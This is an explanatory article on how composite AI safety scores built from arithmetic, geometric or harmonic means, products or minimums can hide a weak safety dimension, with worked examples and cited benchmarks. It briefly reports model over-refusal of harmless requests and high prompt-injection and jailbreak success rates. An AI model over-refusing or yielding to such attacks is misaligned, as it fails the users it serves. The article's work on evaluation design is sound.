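# Adding, Multiplying or Taking the Minimum: How Composite Safety Scores Treat a Weak Dimension

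## What is a composite safety score, and when does it hide a weakness?

A composite safety score uses a formula to combine several safety measurements of an AI system into a single number. Each measurement covers one dimension of safety, such as resistance to adversarial prompts or protection of private data. The score is a type of composite indicator, which international bodies also use to compare countries on matters like competitiveness or technological development. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008), a standard guide to building them, lists several drawbacks. The most important for safety is that a composite "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its construction is not transparent. An AI system can do badly on one dimension and still get a respectable total, depending largely on the formula.

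### What a safety evaluation produces

Most safety evaluations of language models send the model a set of prompts and classify its answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on binary outcomes, where each answer passes or fails and the result is a percentage.

One common percentage is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A high rate is good there because the requests are harmful, but refusing harmless requests is a defect, known as over-refusal, which developers usually report separately. For example, in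 its August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 (the document that publishes the model's test results), Anthropic gave a harmless response rate of 98.76% on requests that violate its rules and listed the refusal rate on benign requests in a separate table.

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer.

Often a judge, meaning a model or classifier, labels answers as safe or harmful. Some judges also grade severity. In *SafeRBench* (2025), a test of models that reason at length before answering, a language model rates each answer's potential harm from 0 to 3. Grades carry more information than a pass or a fail, but they can be unreliable. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those 36 gave a principled reason for where they set the levels.

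### Why people want one number

These outputs are measured on different scales and do not always improve together. On cyber-related test cases in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often. Whether Sonnet 5 is safer depends on how much more over-refusal one would accept for a given gain in refusals of malicious requests. A developer choosing between two versions has to make this trade-off, and a composite score fixes it in advance. The trade-off is avoided only when a new model is better on every measure. OpenAI claimed this for GPT-6 Astra, reporting that it handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones.

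Composite scores are also aimed at buyers. Superagent, a vendor of AI security products, publishes a "Safety Score" in its *Safety Benchmark for AI*, which averages prompt resistance, data protection and factual accuracy into a measure of readiness for deployment. Because this is a commercial page, it is evidence of demand for such scores but of little else. For regulators and other officials, the OECD handbook makes the general case that a composite summarizes a many-sided reality for decision-makers, and that most readers find it easier to interpret than many separate indicators.

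The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows both the appeal and the drawback of a composite score. It grades companies rather than AI systems on six domains, and averages the domain scores to get the overall grade. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+ overall but got a D+ in Existential Safety, the domain that covers preparedness for extreme risks from future systems. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a short news item, reported the results by overall grade. The institute prints the domain grades directly below the overall ones, but a reader who sees only the C+ will miss the D+.

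Some researchers provide a composite score reluctantly. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), which compares twelve models, includes one in an appendix "for readers who want one number" and limits its use to describing each model's profile.

### From measurements to a score

A composite safety score combines several measured dimensions of safety into one number. Each dimension is first reversed if necessary so that higher means safer, then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A component here is a dimension that has been adjusted in this way.

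Reversing a score so that higher is better takes simple arithmetic, but it is easy to get wrong. An attack success rate of 0.9 becomes a component of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A refusal rate on harmful prompts can stay as it is, but a refusal rate on harmless prompts has to be reversed. FORTRESS, a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, reports an Average Risk Score and an Over-Refusal Score, and lower is better for both. Anyone combining those two scores with a harmless response rate, where higher is better, would need to reverse both first.

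Rescaling puts the components on a common range. For example, a severity rating from 0 to 3 can be divided by 3. Min-max rescaling, a common alternative, subtracts the lowest value in the sample from each value and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. The worst system in the sample then gets 0 and the best gets 1, however good or bad they are in absolute terms. Some formulas are very sensitive to which raw measurement becomes 0. A shared scale also does not make the underlying tests comparable, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions about its own table of ten models and seven indicators, in which 13 of the 70 cells are estimates.

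The last step needs an aggregation rule, the formula that turns components into a composite score. For n components x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, five rules cover nearly everything in use:

- Arithmetic mean: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with weights w that add up to 1; with equal weights, (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.
- Raw product: x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ.
- Geometric mean: (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n), the n-th root of the raw product.
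- Harmonic mean: n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ), for components above 0.
- Minimum rule: the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ.

The rules differ in how far they let high components offset a low one. Caperna's *Aggregation methods*, a set of training slides from the Joint Research Centre, describes the arithmetic mean as the simplest and most widespread choice. *Position* (2026), a paper on how long evaluation results stay valid, objects to using this mean as a silent default and recommends the minimum rule for safety-critical evaluation. Other papers use rules that allow less offsetting than the arithmetic mean but more than the minimum. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a weighted geometric mean because it treats each component as necessary evidence. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which scores prompting strategies on moral reasoning and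 safety, uses a harmonic mean.

This step also involves a choice of weights, which can go unnoticed. *SafeRBench* goes through all three steps. It rescales ten indicators to the range from 0 to 1, then averages four of them into a Risk Exposure Score, where low is good, and the other six into a Safety Awareness Score, where high is good. Overall Safety is 0.5 × (1 − Risk Exposure + Safety Awareness). The two scores count equally, so each exposure indicator carries more weight (1/8) than each awareness indicator (1/12). A hypothetical model with the worst possible value on one exposure indicator, such as the harmfulness of its answers, and perfect values on the rest would still score 0.875.

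Averaging often starts within a single component, before the components are combined, so a component score of 0.8 may hide a sub-task score of 0.2. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) averages several sub-tasks within each dimension. Because this mean can dilute an extreme failure, the paper also gives the score of the worst sub-task and the averages of the worst three and worst five.

### Two tests for a hidden weakness

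Here, a composite score hides a weakness when one component is below its own acceptable level but the system still passes overall or outranks a system with no such component. A low component is not hidden if it lowers the composite enough for the system to be rejected or to rank below its sounder rivals. This definition gives two tests, one for passing and one for ranking.

The threshold test is whether a system can pass the overall threshold with a component below its acceptable level. It suits a buyer or regulator who must accept or reject one system. The ranking test is whether a system with such a component outranks one whose components are all acceptable. It suits a leaderboard or a choice between two candidates.

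Both situations appear in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements. Under Lonkar's rule, a system qualifies for automatic processing only if its overall score reaches a threshold and its rate of each type of critical error, such as a lost minus sign, stays within its own limit. The rule uses the upper end of a confidence interval for each error rate, so a small test sample counts against the system. In Lonkar's hypothetical example, a ranking by overall score would wrongly pick a system that breaks the limit on sign errors over one that scores lower but meets every limit.

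Both tests require an acceptable level for each component, and these levels can differ. A system that safely handles 90% of requests for help with biological weapons may be unacceptable, while one that answers 90% of harmless questions may only be irritating. Lonkar asks for weights and limits to be fixed before anyone looks at the results. This is sensible because a limit chosen afterwards can always be set just below the weakest component's score.

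Measured data include clear cases of weaknesses that the threshold test detects. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) tested twenty models in ten domains. The six best models all had mean safety scores above 83%, yet none of them gave safe answers more than half the time in Privacy & Impersonation. A buyer who required an overall score of 80% and mostly safe answers in every domain would have found that all six met the first requirement and failed the second. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current products, but the pattern does not depend on the models' age. The ranking test is less useful here because it needs a sound competitor, and there may be none when every model shares the weakness.

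### Four systems with five components

Small invented systems make it possible to compare the rules directly. Take five equally weighted components, each from 0 to 1 with higher meaning safer, and four systems:

| System | Components |
|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| D | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.3 |

System A is strong in four dimensions but very weak in the fifth, where it scores 0.1. If that dimension is resistance to jailbreaks, the score could mean that nine in ten adversarial prompts get a harmful answer. System B is equally mediocre in every dimension. System C is as weak in every dimension as A is in its fifth. System D is flawless except for one component, which is weak but not close to zero.

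Suppose the acceptable level is 0.5 for every component. A has one component below that level and B has none, so by the ranking test, any rule that ranks A above B hides a weakness.

The arithmetic mean of System A is (4 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.74. Its raw product is 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.0656, and the fifth root of that, the geometric mean, is 0.58. The reciprocals of its components add up to 4 × 1.11 + 10 = 14.44, so the harmonic mean is 5 / 14.44 = 0.35. The minimum is 0.10. System B scores 0.7 on all five components, so its minimum and all three means are also 0.7, while its raw product is 0.7⁵ = 0.168.

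| Rule | System A | System B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.74 | 0.70 | A |
| Raw product | 0.066 | 0.168 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.70 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 0.35 | 0.70 | B |
| Minimum rule | 0.10 | 0.70 | B |

Only the arithmetic mean ranks the system with the broken component higher. Caperna shows the same reversal with two criteria, "Safe" and "Yummy", on a ten-point scale. An option that scores 9 for safety and 2 for taste beats one that scores 5 on both under the arithmetic mean (5.5 to 5.0), but loses under the geometric mean (4.2 to 5.0).

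The threshold test gives a similar result, but it depends on where the threshold is set. At an overall threshold of 0.70, A passes under the arithmetic mean and fails under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum rule. At 0.55, A would also pass under the geometric mean, even though one of its components is 0.1. The raw product needs a lower threshold, because even B, whose components are all an acceptable 0.7, scores only 0.168.

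The available comparisons suggest that changing the rule reorders real systems less often than the example might lead one to expect. *ProMoral-Bench* recomputed its ranking of prompting strategies under four variants of its formula, and no strategy moved by more than one place. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well 26 models handle very long texts, found near-identical rankings under the harmonic, arithmetic and geometric means, with no model moving by more than three places. Large reversals need profiles as lopsided as A's, and few of the candidates in those two samples can have had them. The scores themselves are far less stable than the rankings. One lopsided strategy in *ProMoral-Bench* rose from 0.224 under the harmonic mean to 0.392 under the arithmetic mean, so the choice of rule can determine whether a candidate meets a fixed pass mark.

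## Why does a near-zero component pull a product down, and how do sums and minimums differ?

System A, with four components at 0.9 and one at 0.1, scores 0.74 under the arithmetic mean, 0.58 under the geometric mean and 0.10 under the minimum rule. The rules differ in how much they lower the score for the low component and how much of that loss the high components can offset.

### The geometric mean averages logarithms

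The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and taking an n-th root divides a logarithm by n. For the geometric mean G of n components this gives:

log G = (log x₁ + log x₂ + … + log xₙ) / n

With unequal weights that add up to 1, each logarithm is multiplied by its own weight instead of 1/n. The OECD handbook likewise states that adding up weighted logarithms amounts to a geometric aggregation of the original values.

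The geometric mean is therefore an ordinary average on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out low values. The natural logarithm of 1 is 0, that of 0.9 is −0.11, that of 0.1 is −2.30 and that of 0.001 is −6.91. The logarithm has no lower limit as a component nears 0. The other components cannot make up for a very large negative term, because each can contribute at most 0. In an arithmetic mean, by contrast, a component that drops from 1 to 0 lowers the score by its weight, which is 0.2 for one of five equal components.

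Halving one of five equally weighted components cuts the geometric mean by 13%, whether the component falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01, because each halving subtracts 0.69 from the component's natural logarithm. The arithmetic mean falls by 0.08 in the first case but by only 0.002 in the second, so it barely changes when an already weak component gets twice as bad.

Because the logarithms add up, an evaluator can also calculate each component's share of the total loss. System A's five logarithms add up to −2.72, and its fifth component accounts for −2.30 of that, or 85%. Keith-Norambuena (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Justification for Composite Coherence in Event-Based Narrative Extraction*, uses this property to diagnose weak storylines in software that links news articles. He scores each link by the geometric mean of two similarity measures, and splitting the logarithm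 shows which of the two makes a storyline weak. A safety score could include the same breakdown without further measurements.

### How much one component moves the score

The slope of a score in one component is the change in the score per unit of change in that component while the others stay fixed. For a component x with weight w, the slopes are:

- Arithmetic mean: w, whatever the value of x.
- Geometric mean: w × G / x.
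- Minimum rule: 1 if x is the single lowest component, 0 if it is not.

The geometric mean's slope with respect to a component has that component in the denominator, so the slope grows as the component shrinks. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) defines its index as a weighted geometric mean of ten capabilities, such as planning and memory, and points to this slope as a measure of how much the index gains from improving each one.

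In System A, the geometric mean has a slope of 0.2 × 0.58 / 0.1 = 1.16 with respect to the weak component and 0.2 × 0.58 / 0.9 = 0.13 with respect to each strong one. The arithmetic mean has a slope of 0.2 for all five components. In System B, where every component is 0.7, the geometric mean also has a slope of 0.2 throughout. The two means therefore respond alike to small changes around a balanced profile and diverge only as the profile becomes uneven.

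*Step 6*, an earlier set of training slides (Caperna, 2018), gives an example with larger changes. A country scores 10.0 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation on a ten-point scale. One extra point on sanitation raises the geometric mean by about 20%, while one extra point on drinking water raises it by about 4%. The arithmetic mean rises by 4.5% in either case. If the country gains a point on drinking water and loses one on sanitation, the arithmetic mean stays the same, but the geometric mean falls by nearly a third.

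Caperna rightly counts this as an incentive to improve weak dimensions, but its strength depends on how much harder they are to improve than strong ones. Under the geometric mean, a small improvement in System A's weak component raises the score nine times as much as the same improvement in a strong one. A developer who cares only about the score will work on the weak component first, unless improving it takes more than nine times the effort. Some safety problems may well be that much harder than others.

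### Exchange rates, and why only zero is a veto

Dividing the slope for component i by the slope for component j gives an exchange rate, the number of points j must gain to offset a one-point loss in i.

- Arithmetic mean: wᵢ / wⱼ.
- Geometric mean: (wᵢ / wⱼ) × (xⱼ / xᵢ).
- Minimum rule: no rate exists, because no gain elsewhere offsets a fall in the lowest component.

The trade-off rate between System A's weak component and a strong one is 1 under the arithmetic mean and 9 under the geometric mean. Caperna warns that weights in both means express such trade-offs and should not be read as degrees of importance. An evaluator who gives jailbreak resistance and factual accuracy equal weights in an arithmetic mean accepts one point of accuracy as compensation for each point of jailbreak resistance lost, whatever the level of either.

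The geometric mean also lets one indicator offset another at a constant rate, but the rate is in percentages. According to the OECD handbook, the ratio of two indicators' weights gives the percentage increase in one that makes up for a one percent decline in the other. In *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) compare 13 methods for measuring wellbeing. They likewise note that a proportional gain can fully offset a proportional deficit. They call the geometric mean only "partially non-compensatory" and add that it does not treat a minimum acceptable level as a hard limit.

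Suppose the developer of System A raises one strong component from 0.9 to 1.0 and lets the weak one slip. Under the arithmetic mean, the weak component can fall from 0.1 to 0 without lowering the score. Under the geometric mean, it can fall only to 0.09, since 1.0 × 0.09 equals 0.9 × 0.1. The same improvement still offsets some deterioration under the geometric mean, but only a tenth as much.

Under the geometric mean, strong components can compensate only so much for a weak one, because no component can exceed 1. If all four strong components reached 1.0, the fifth could fall to 0.066 before the score dropped below its original 0.58. In general, a component with value x and weight w caps the geometric mean at x^w, the score of a system that is perfect everywhere else. At a weight of 0.2, the cap is 0.63 for a component of 0.1, 0.40 for 0.01 and 0.25 for 0.001. A system that safely handled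 one adversarial prompt in a thousand could still score 0.25, well above System C's 0.1. The cap is higher when there are more components, since each then has a smaller weight.

In a geometric mean, only a component of exactly 0 brings the cap to 0. Only a zero component can therefore act as a veto, settling the result whatever the other components are.

Chojecki's index for robots combines reliability, safety and the agreement between simulated and real performance in a geometric mean, so that good task performance cannot make up for unsafe behavior. The veto also depends on a separate rule that sets the safety score to 0 after any critical incident, such as a severe injury. Because the mean multiplies the scores, the combined score is then 0 too.

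The same index shows the drawback of letting a zero on the wrong dimension veto the whole score. Chojecki also scores self-revision, a system's ability to improve itself without human help, and the two lowest levels of his scale have a self-revision score of 0. His formula therefore gives every system at those levels an overall index of 0, so a fixed office script scores the same as an agent that plans and uses several tools.

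Older engineering work chose the zero point deliberately. *The Desirability Function* (Harrington, 1965) proposed a score for industrial quality control that converts each measured property of a manufactured item to a desirability between 0 and 1, then takes the geometric mean. *Simultaneous Optimization of Several Response Variables* (Derringer and Suich, 1980) changed the conversion so that a property at or below its minimum acceptable value gets a desirability of exactly 0. An item with one unacceptable property then scores 0 overall, however good the rest. Many AI safety scores use the multiplication but not this conversion. Their 0 means that a system failed every test prompt, which is far below what anyone would accept.

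A zero also acts as a veto only at the level where scores are multiplied. Caperna describes the European Skills Index as using an arithmetic mean within each dimension and a geometric mean across dimensions. If a safety score had this structure, with five dimensions of five sub-tasks each, a system that scored zero on one sub-task and perfectly on the rest would get 0.8 in that dimension and 0.96 overall.

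### A weighted sum can always mask a complete failure

Lonkar proves that no choice of positive weights protects an arithmetic mean against masking, a result he calls "compensatory masking". Suppose the most important component has weight w. System P scores 0 on that component and 1 on all the others, so its weighted sum is 1 − w. System Q scores b on every component, so its weighted sum is b. Whenever 0 < b < 1 − w, the sum ranks P above Q.

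With five equal weights, P scores 0.80 despite failing completely on the critical component, so it beats a system that scores 0.79 on everything. Giving that component more weight reduces the problem but does not remove it. At a weight of 0.5, P scores 0.50 and still beats every balanced system below that level. The sum stops masking the failure only when the critical component has a weight of 1 and the other components no longer count.

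Lonkar's proof shows more than his proposition states. The proposition says that there are always two systems for which the weighted sum ranks the one with the lower critical component higher. The same is true of the other rules. Under the geometric mean with five equal weights, a system with 0.1 on the critical component and 1.0 elsewhere scores 0.63 and ranks above a system with 0.6 throughout. Under the minimum rule, a system with 0.3 on the critical component and 1.0 elsewhere ranks above one with 0.9 on the critical component and 0.1 on another. The proof shows how the sum differs from these rules, because the sum ranks P above Q even though P scores 0 on the critical component and Q has no weak component. The geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum rule all give P a score of 0.

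These extra cases support Lonkar's broader conclusion that a composite score cannot by itself certify that a system meets a safety constraint, though it may rank systems that have already met it. His argument is purely mathematical, so it shows that masking is possible but not how often real systems have profiles like P's.

### One family of rules

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means. For an exponent p and weights that add up to 1:

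M = (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + … + wₙxₙ^p)^(1/p)

An exponent of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p falls toward minus infinity, the smallest component dominates the sum and M approaches the minimum. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it contains 1/p, but M approaches the geometric mean G as p approaches 0, so G is taken as the power mean with exponent 0. For p close to 0, x^p is close to 1 + p log x, so the sum in brackets is close to 1 plus p times the weighted average of the logarithms. The logarithm of M therefore approaches that weighted average, which is log G.

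The exchange rate follows the exponent as well. In any power mean it is (wᵢ / wⱼ) × (xⱼ / xᵢ)^(1−p). For System A's weak component against a strong one, with equal weights, that is 9^(1−p):

| Rule | Exponent p | Score of System A | Slope in the weak component | Slope in a strong component | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 0.13 | 9 |
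| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.35 | 2.40 | 0.03 | 81 |
| Minimum rule | −∞ | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | none |

Strictness is therefore a matter of degree. An evaluator could pick an exponent of −0.5 or −3 as easily as any of the four in the table, and the choice determines how much strength in other dimensions it takes to offset a weak one.

The choice of rule matters most when the components are far apart. Keith-Norambuena compares the rules on two pairs of components. For 0.6 and 0.5, every rule from the minimum to the maximum gives a score between 0.50 and 0.60. For 0.9 and 0.1, the minimum gives 0.10, the harmonic mean 0.18, the geometric mean 0.30, the arithmetic mean 0.50 and the maximum 0.90.

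The exponent also determines whether a single zero makes the whole score zero. If one component with weight w is 0 and the rest are perfect, a power mean with a positive exponent p gives (1 − w)^(1/p). At a weight of 0.2, that is 0.80 for the arithmetic mean, 0.64 for an exponent of 0.5 and 0.11 for an exponent of 0.1. At an exponent of 0 or below, the score is 0. The geometric mean, whose exponent is 0, is thus the most lenient power mean in which other components cannot offset a complete failure. It is a natural compromise, but the harmonic mean and the minimum also give 0 in this case, so this property alone is no reason to prefer the geometric mean to them.

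### What singles out the geometric mean?

Keith-Norambuena lists four conditions that only the geometric mean satisfies as a rule for combining two components: a zero in either component gives zero, the order of the components does not matter, the logarithm of the score splits into one term per component, and two equal components give a score equal to both. Without the logarithm condition, the harmonic mean and the minimum also qualify, so the argument for the geometric mean depends on that condition. He imposes it because some algorithms for finding storylines need values that add up along a path. That reason does not apply to safety scores, which have no such paths, although the breakdown by component is still convenient. He says that the geometric mean is the natural choice under his conditions but is not best for every purpose.

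*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* derives the same rule for its Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score (RAFS), which estimates whether a model's written mathematical reasoning is sound and supports its final answer. The score combines the validity of the steps, the support they give to the answer, the agreement among repeated answers, and the stability of the reasoning behind those answers. The paper requires a zero in any component to give a zero overall. It also requires constant relative sensitivity, so that a one percent change in a component always changes the score by a fixed percentage. This second requirement is the geometric mean's proportional exchange rate, so the derivation assumes a fixed rate of compensation even though the paper calls its rule "intentionally non-compensatory".

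The RAFS paper also compares the rules by holding three equally weighted components at 0.9 and varying the fourth. When the fourth is 0, the arithmetic mean is still about 0.68, while the geometric mean and the minimum are 0. As the fourth rises, the minimum equals it until it reaches 0.9, and the geometric mean increases along a smooth curve. These curves are calculated from the formulas, so they illustrate the design but do not validate it. The paper describes a planned experiment to test whether the geometric mean catches more reasoning failures than the arithmetic mean, the minimum and a learned rule.

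The designers of RAFS seem not to have trusted the geometric mean everywhere. A mathematical solution can have many steps, and one fatal step invalidates it, so RAFS scores the validity of the steps by mixing the geometric mean with the minimum: ρ × geometric mean + (1 − ρ) × minimum, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 fitted to data. Each point lost on the lowest step then lowers the result by at least 1 − ρ points, however many good steps there are.

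There is little evidence from actual use, and it comes from outside safety. Keith-Norambuena's software used different rules to build storylines from four collections of documents, and he had a language model rate their quality. The rules produced different storylines, but the ratings did not differ significantly. He concludes that the choice of rule is a modeling decision. For a safety score, the choice should probably depend on how far the evaluator is willing to let strong dimensions make up for a weak one.

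He does identify one practical advantage of the geometric mean. Raising every component to the same positive power never changes its ranking, but can reverse the ranking of an arithmetic mean. The pair 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.50 and ranks below the pair 0.52 and 0.52. After squaring, the first pair averages 0.41 and the second 0.27, so the first ranks higher. In a safety test, if a system handles each attempt safely with probability x, and attempts are independent, it handles two in a row safely with probability x². An evaluator who switched from requiring one safe attempt per prompt to requiring two could therefore reverse an arithmetic ranking without any change in the systems.

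Keith-Norambuena rejects the harmonic mean partly because it comes too close to the minimum when one component is much lower than the other. For components of 0.9 and 0.01, the harmonic mean is 0.02 and the geometric mean is 0.09. Staying close to the minimum may be a defect for storylines, but an evaluator who fears that one broken safeguard will go unnoticed could reasonably count it as a benefit.

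### What the minimum rule ignores

Taking the minimum prevents strong dimensions from compensating at all for a weak one, but it discards most of the information in the profile. It gives System A and System C the same score, 0.10, although the other three rules in the table score A far higher than C.

The minimum correctly gives Systems A and C the same score if the threat is an attacker who can choose which component to target, because attacking A's fifth component succeeds as often as attacking C. Ordinary users send requests of all kinds, so the tie is a mistake for them because C fails far more often.

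The minimum also stays the same through many changes in the components. Raising all four of A's strong components to 1.0 would leave its score at 0.10. In System B, where all five components are tied, the score rises only if all five rise. If A's four strong components fell one by one from 0.9 to 0.1, A would become identical to C but its score would stay at 0.10 throughout, so a regulator who tracked only the minimum from one version to the next would see no deterioration.

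### The raw product and the lesson of water quality

If every system has the same components, the raw product ranks them exactly as the equally weighted geometric mean does, because taking the n-th root never changes which of two positive numbers is larger. The slopes differ in size, but the exchange rate between two components is xⱼ / xᵢ in both cases. System A scores less than half as much as System B under the raw product, but about five-sixths as much under the geometric mean. When multiplication "more than halves" a weak system's score, the size of the drop may therefore be due more to the missing root than to the system's weakness.

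The scale does matter for a pass mark, and water quality researchers have terms for what can go wrong. A water quality index combines sub-indices for separate measurements, such as dissolved oxygen and suspended solids, into one rating. *Describing Water Quality with Aggregate Index* (Swamee and Tyagi, 2000) discusses two faults of such indices, ambiguity and eclipsing. Ambiguity occurs when every sub-index is acceptable but the overall index is not. *Improved Method for Aggregation of Water Quality Subindices* defines eclipsing, the opposite fault, as the failure of the overall index to reflect poor quality in one or more variables. A composite safety score has this fault when it passes the overall threshold despite a weak dimension.

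If 0.5 remains the acceptable level for every component and is also the pass mark for the composite, no power mean is ambiguous. Any power mean lies between the lowest and highest components, so if all components reach 0.5, the composite does too. However, every power mean except the minimum can eclipse. The geometric mean passes System A. The harmonic mean fails it, but passes a system with one component at 0.3 and four at 1.0, giving it a score of 0.68.

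When all components are between 0 and 1, the raw product is never higher than the smallest one, so a system with any component below 0.5 fails. The product therefore cannot eclipse a weak component at this pass mark, but it has the reverse problem of being badly ambiguous, since System B also fails.

The minimum rule has neither fault here. Designers of water quality indices have used it, along with additive, harmonic and hybrid formulas. One objection in that field is that it gives no composite picture of the water because it uses only the worst reading.

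An evaluator could lower the raw product's pass mark until every acceptable system passes. A system with all five components at the acceptable level of 0.5 has a product of 0.5⁵ = 0.031, so the pass mark would have to be 0.031. This is equivalent to a pass mark of 0.5 on the geometric mean, and System A would pass with a product of 0.066.

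## How weak must a component be before a product score shows it?

System D scores 1.0 on four components and 0.3 on the fifth, well below the acceptable level of 0.5. Its geometric mean is 0.3^(1/5) = 0.79, while System B, which scores an acceptable 0.7 on every component, gets 0.70. System A had a lower geometric mean than B because A's weak component scored only 0.1. With a weak score of 0.3, D ranks above B, and at a pass mark of 0.75, D passes and B fails.

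The arithmetic mean (0.86 for D) and the raw product (0.30 for D, 0.17 for B) also rank D above B. The harmonic mean puts D just behind B, at 0.68, and only the minimum rule puts it far behind, at 0.30. A system with four perfect components has a lower geometric mean than B only when its fifth component is below 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A fifth component between 0.17 and 0.5 is unacceptable by the evaluator's own standard, yet the system still scores higher than B.

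*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organizations use AI models, suggests a check that safety evaluators could borrow. It ranks organizations by both the arithmetic and the geometric mean of the same three metrics. According to the paper, if the two rankings diverge substantially, some organization's good arithmetic score depends on strong metrics making up for a weak one. This check would expose System A, which beats B under one mean and loses under the other, but it would miss System D, which beats B under both. Because both means may hide the same weak component, agreement between the rankings is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

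### Dilution by the number of components

With n equally weighted components, the cap that a component of value x puts on the geometric mean is x^(1/n). As n grows, this cap approaches 1 for any x above 0. For a weak component of 0.1 among otherwise perfect ones:

| Number of components | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
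| 5 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

Every rule except the minimum dilutes the weak component. If one of n components scores x and the rest score 1, the arithmetic mean loses exactly (1 − x)/n, and the geometric mean loses about −ln(x)/n when n is large. The ratio between these losses depends only on x. It is about 2.6 for a component of 0.1, 1.7 for 0.3 and 1.4 for 0.5. In a large benchmark, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean therefore multiplies a small penalty by two or three at most, unless the component is very close to zero. With twenty components, one of them at 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.97 and the arithmetic mean 0.98.

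Fixing a component's weight stops this dilution. An evaluator who expands a benchmark from five components to twenty, but keeps the weight of jailbreak resistance at 0.2, still gets a score of 0.63 when jailbreak resistance is 0.1 and the rest are perfect. A fixed weight protects only the dimensions the evaluator chose in advance, and the other nineteen share the remaining 0.8.

Dilution also gives developers a way to raise a score without making anything safer. System A has five components and a geometric mean of 0.58. If an evaluator adds five tests on which every system gets a perfect score, A's geometric mean rises to 0.76. This can happen unintentionally, because benchmarks tend to accumulate tests and older tests tend to become easy.

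Papers that justify the geometric mean with examples usually choose ones with few components. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for software that generates long videos, combines three: whether the video meets its specification, stays consistent and is plausible. The paper compares a video that scores 0.6 on all three with one that scores 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but the second has a geometric mean of only 0.335. Its geometric mean is this low because there are just three components and one is almost zero. If the lowest score were 0.29 instead of 0.05, both videos would have a geometric mean of about 0.6.

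In the four-component example in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, three components are at 0.9. The arithmetic mean is about 0.68 when the fourth is at 0, and the geometric mean is about 0.68 when the fourth is at 0.3. A reader who finds 0.68 too generous for a system with a failed component may also find it too generous for a system with a component at 0.3.

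Safety test suites can be much larger. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the Frontier Hazard Tracker from the AI safety company Gray Swan covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in content that an AI system processes. These attacks succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, which gives a component of 0.057. In an equally weighted geometric mean of all 17 benchmarks, a model with this result and perfect scores elsewhere would get 0.84. The real model would score lower, because few models get a perfect score on any of the benchmarks.

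### What a pass mark lets through

If the pass mark on the geometric mean is T, a system with n − 1 perfect components passes as long as the remaining component scores at least Tⁿ. The table gives this lowest passing score for three values of T.

| Number of components | Pass mark 0.7 | Pass mark 0.8 | Pass mark 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
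| 20 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

At a pass mark of 0.8, a system can pass with one component as low as 0.33 if there are five components, 0.11 if there are ten and 0.01 if there are twenty. With twenty components, a system could give harmful answers to 98 out of 100 adversarial prompts and still pass.

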